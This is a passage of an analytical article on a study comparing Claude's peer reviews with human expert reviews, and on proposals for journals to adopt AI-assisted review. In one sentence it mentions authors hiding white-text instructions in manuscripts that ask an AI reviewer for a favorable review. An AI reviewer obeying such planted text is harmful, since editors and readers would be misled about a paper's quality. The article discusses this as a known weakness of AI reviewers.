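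Researchers could isolate the effect of the model by having Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5 review the same papers under the Carnegie Mellon rules. The papers would have to be new, because the journals have published the reviews of the original 82 papers and Opus 4.8 may have been trained on them.

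## What the study did not measure, and the journal policies its authors proposed

The rapidPeer study tested only the reviews themselves. King and Worthington write that they did not measure how much later revisions improved the papers, or the "collective consequences" of switching to AI reviewing. They still discuss how journals might use AI, including a procedure in which authors would get an AI review before submitting.

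### What happened after the review

A better review may not lead to a better paper. Suppose Claude gives an economist 14 good suggestions and the human expert gives five. The economist might follow all five of the expert's suggestions but, given Claude's 14, make the ten easiest changes and put off the hardest and most important one. It is also unclear how much human reviewing improves papers, since King and Worthington's list of complaints about it includes "little overall evidence of improved quality."

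The obvious experiment would send half of rapidPeer's new manuscripts to human experts and half to Claude. Specialists would then compare each paper before and after revision, without knowing which kind of review the author had received. Finding enough papers would be difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16/*d*² papers, where *d* is the difference in average improvement between the groups, in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.5, which is fairly large, the experiment needs about 128 papers in total, slightly more than rapidPeer's entire collection. If *d* is 0.3, it needs about 356. At its past rate, rapidPeer would take more than 20 years to collect that many, but a big conference could do it in one year.

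The study also can't show whether AI gives editors good advice on what to accept, because neither Claude nor the experts wrote their reviews for that purpose. King and Worthington cite earlier research suggesting that AI reviewers can be too lenient and fail to reward novelty. Both faults would do more harm in a recommendation to an editor than in advice to an author.

Following papers for several years to see which ones held up would be a better test of AI acceptance decisions than measuring agreement with the journal. At a journal that rejects 90% of submissions, a program that rejected everything would agree with the editors 90% of the time. Some of the rapidPeer manuscripts are already old enough for such a follow-up, but Claude may have learned from its training data what became of them.

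The manuscripts' authors rated only the human reviews, so their opinion of Claude's is unknown. They might well have wanted both. In Biswas and colleagues' survey at the AI conference AAAI-26, 53.9% of respondents considered the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not, but 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. The former editors chose between two reviews, and their choice can't show how much an author would lose by receiving only the one they preferred.

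EconoTimes reports that King and Worthington said more evidence would be needed to determine whether their results apply beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. This caution matters more for their policy proposals than for their finding, because an editor in chemistry or history might adopt a procedure that nobody has tested on papers in those fields.

### Narrower research and a few providers

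King and Worthington also worry that broad use of AI could narrow research perspectives and concentrate influence among a few providers. They did not measure these effects and could not have detected them by comparing reviews one paper at a time.

Suppose an unorthodox but sound paper has an even chance of persuading the reviewers at any one journal. If its author tries four journals with independent reviewers, the chance that all four reject it is 1 in 16. If all four use the same model and it gives the same verdict each time, the chance is 1 in 2. The risk is higher because the model repeats its mistake at every journal, even though it is no worse than a human reviewer on any single paper.

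Some evidence suggests that AI reviews are less varied than human ones. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did. Dolan reports that human reviewers raised more varied points than ChatGPT in a study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. Cornel Nesseler predicts the outcome stated in his title, *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*. But King and Worthington list resistance to unorthodox findings among human reviewers' well-known faults. Nobody has yet shown that a field reviewed mostly by AI would be more conventional than one reviewed by people.

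A pilot at one journal would not settle this. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a similar proposal for AI-supported review, recommends that journals run experiments to measure, among other things, how AI affects the treatment of novel or risky work. Such an experiment would show whether one journal had become more cautious, but the problem in the four-journal example appears only after many journals adopt the same model.

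Part of the worry about providers is that they could set a field's standards. If an AI company's update made its model harsher on small samples, every journal using the model would become harsher on them too, perhaps without any editor having chosen the change. Hamroun's test on published articles showed that models differ a great deal in severity. Journals could reduce the risk by using several models, or by testing each new version on old manuscripts before switching.

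### The proposed procedure

In the main proposal, as Turner describes it, a journal publishes an official review prompt, and authors run it on their draft, revise, and run it again. They submit the paper with the final AI review and a letter about any open questions or remaining disagreements with the AI. The editor reads this material and decides. The sentence Turner quotes from the paper begins with "Third," so this was one of at least three options that King and Worthington offered journals.

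In Turner's account, the editor also gets a second AI review, written with a prompt that the journal keeps private, and calls in human reviewers for hard cases. Turner seems to present these steps as part of King and Worthington's plan, but they may be Turner's own, since the sentence quoted from the paper covers only the official prompt, the AI review and the letter. Turner also notes that the plan is close to a half-serious proposal by Paul Bloom, the journal editor who had called for a comparison like this one.

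| Step | Tested result that supports it | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The journal publishes a review prompt | Claude's reviews won with both the ordinary guidelines and a special prompt | The prompt still exposes weak papers after authors have practiced on it |
| Authors revise before submitting | GPT-5.5 and the former editors preferred the AI reviews | Following the AI's advice improves the paper |
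| Authors explain their disagreements | 37% of Claude's matched reviews contained a false statement, so authors need a way to object | Editors can tell a sound objection from a convenient one |
| The editor gets a second, private AI review | Claude's advantage did not depend on one prompt | The second review finds problems that the first one missed |
| Human reviewers handle hard cases | The former editors preferred the human review in 4 of 30 judgments | The editor can recognize a hard case |
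| The editor decides | None | The new material leads to better decisions than human reports do |

Support is strongest for the second step, which authors can take without any change in journal policy. It weakens as the procedure gets closer to a publication decision.

### Practicing on a public prompt

In the study, Claude reviewed drafts whose authors had never seen its comments. Under the proposal, authors would revise until the AI had few criticisms left, so the final review would reflect both the paper's quality and the time its author had spent addressing the AI's criticisms.

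Authors could also run the official prompt several times and choose the most favorable review, since a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Suppose the prompt gives each paper a score out of 10, and repeated scores for the same paper follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of ten scores would then be, on average, about 0.8 points above the paper's average score. The journal could prevent this by running the official prompt itself when the paper arrives.

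The second, private prompt would provide a similar check, but the journal would have to give the manuscript to an AI system. Publishers that bar reviewers from doing this, as Panda says Elsevier does, would have to decide whether to let their editors do it. A private prompt also wouldn't stop an author from hiding an instruction to the AI in the manuscript, such as white text asking for a favorable review. King and Worthington list manipulation among the known weaknesses of AI reviewers.

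Honest authors might respond to the prompt in ways that are harder to correct. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a June 2026 blog post, argues that when checks become universal requirements, authors concentrate on signaling rigor through their methods and neglect work that the checks don't reward, such as better theory or exploratory research. This seems plausible for AI reviews because authors can add a requested robustness test in an afternoon but might need a year to improve a theory that a review calls dull. King and Worthington's data can't show whether authors would respond this way, but a journal could check during a trial by comparing first drafts with submitted versions.

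### The burden of answering

Heng Li objects mainly to the effect AI reviews would have on authors in the standard review cycle, where journals require a reply to every comment. Li is much less concerned about AI reviews as optional second opinions. AAAI-26 did not require authors to reply to its AI reviews point by point, and Li found no study that tested AI reviews in a realistic version of the standard cycle.

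The proposed letter would be less work than the one Li fears, since it covers only the remaining disagreements. However, authors who had done everything the AI asked would find it easiest to write. A tired author might add three unnecessary tests because that seems safer than explaining to an editor why they aren't needed. Revising against the prompt could also continue indefinitely, because a model told to find weaknesses will usually find some, even in the fifth draft. A journal could limit the number of rounds, or ask authors to answer only the two or three most serious criticisms.

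The letter would at least let authors object before the editor decides. Nesseler, who regrets accepting a reviewer's generic evaluation instead of demanding a specific one, observes that authors rarely get to complain after a journal rejects their paper. UC Davis likewise recommends giving authors the right to respond to AI reviews.

Li concludes that human expert review "without the influence of AI" is essential to scientific publishing. The lack of realistic studies is a good reason not to force authors to answer AI reviews yet, but it doesn't show that human review must be free of AI. Li even suggests using AI to give reviewers automatic feedback on their reports, citing research by Thakkar and colleagues that found such feedback helpful.

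Li also doubts that journals can enforce a ban, because a reviewer caught by an AI detector can claim to have used AI only to polish a draft. Li would instead let editors discard a review if they strongly suspect that AI wrote all of it. PREreview, a platform where researchers publish reviews of preprints, faces the same problem. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) reports that some reviewers post what appear to be AI reviews without declaring it, while others declare their AI use but publish several reviews very quickly. PREreview wants reviewers to disclose AI use clearly without being punished for it, but still expects people to author all reviews.

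### Who decides what to publish

Turner accepts AI reviews as a way to improve papers but wants an accountable person to decide which papers a journal publishes. King and Worthington's proposal formally meets this condition because the editor makes the decision. But an editor with 40 submissions might simply follow the AI review, and would then be accountable for a decision while having added little judgment to it.

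Turner therefore also wants editors to have human reviewers they trust. UC Davis goes further and would make human reviewers, not only the editor, responsible for final judgments. The disagreement is largely about how often an editor should call on human reviewers, and the rapidPeer study offers little help in deciding that. Under Turner's version of the plan, human reviewers would see only the hard cases, but a paper may look easy because the AI has missed its flaws.

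*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) shows how this could happen. The researchers compared four versions of a Claude reviewer with human reviews of 72 student projects that modeled processes from incomplete observations. Claude was good at catching technical errors that the human reviewers often overlooked, but it was consistently worse at interpreting the statistics and at criticism that required knowledge of the subject. Claude and the human reviewers found largely different problems. The human reviewers were graduate students assessing course projects, so the result may not apply to expert referees. If it does, an editor who sends a paper to human reviewers only when the AI finds it difficult will miss many of the problems that people are best at finding. Sending a random tenth of the apparently easy papers to human reviewers would show how often this happens.

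More human reviewing also means more delay. Turner's own paper on AI in peer review had been under review for more than six months because, after Turner and colleagues revised it in less than a week, at least one reviewer was unavailable or unresponsive. King and Worthington hope that AI can make publishing faster and less adversarial. A model can write a review faster than a person can, but King and Worthington did not test how long the full procedure would take, and quicker decisions might attract more submissions.

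### What reviewing does for a field

Erz has a broader objection, to the implication that people should stop reviewing papers because language models do it very well. Erz argues that this raises a fundamental question about what science is about. Erz believes that the models do review very well, and finds flaws in the study's methods but does not consider them the main problem.

Reviewing also affects the reviewer. A sociologist who reviews six papers a year has to read six unpublished arguments closely and explain where they fail. This probably makes the sociologist a better researcher, and it helps people in the field work out together what counts as good evidence. If an AI system wrote those six reviews, the papers' authors might get better advice while the sociologist learned nothing. King and Worthington could not have detected this loss by comparing the reviews.

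This argument has limits, because researchers also read each other's work in seminars and at conferences, and some reviewers learn little from a task they resent. Handing reviews to AI would also save the median economist surveyed nine working days a year. Whether the field would gain depends on how economists would use that time and how much they now learn from the papers they review.
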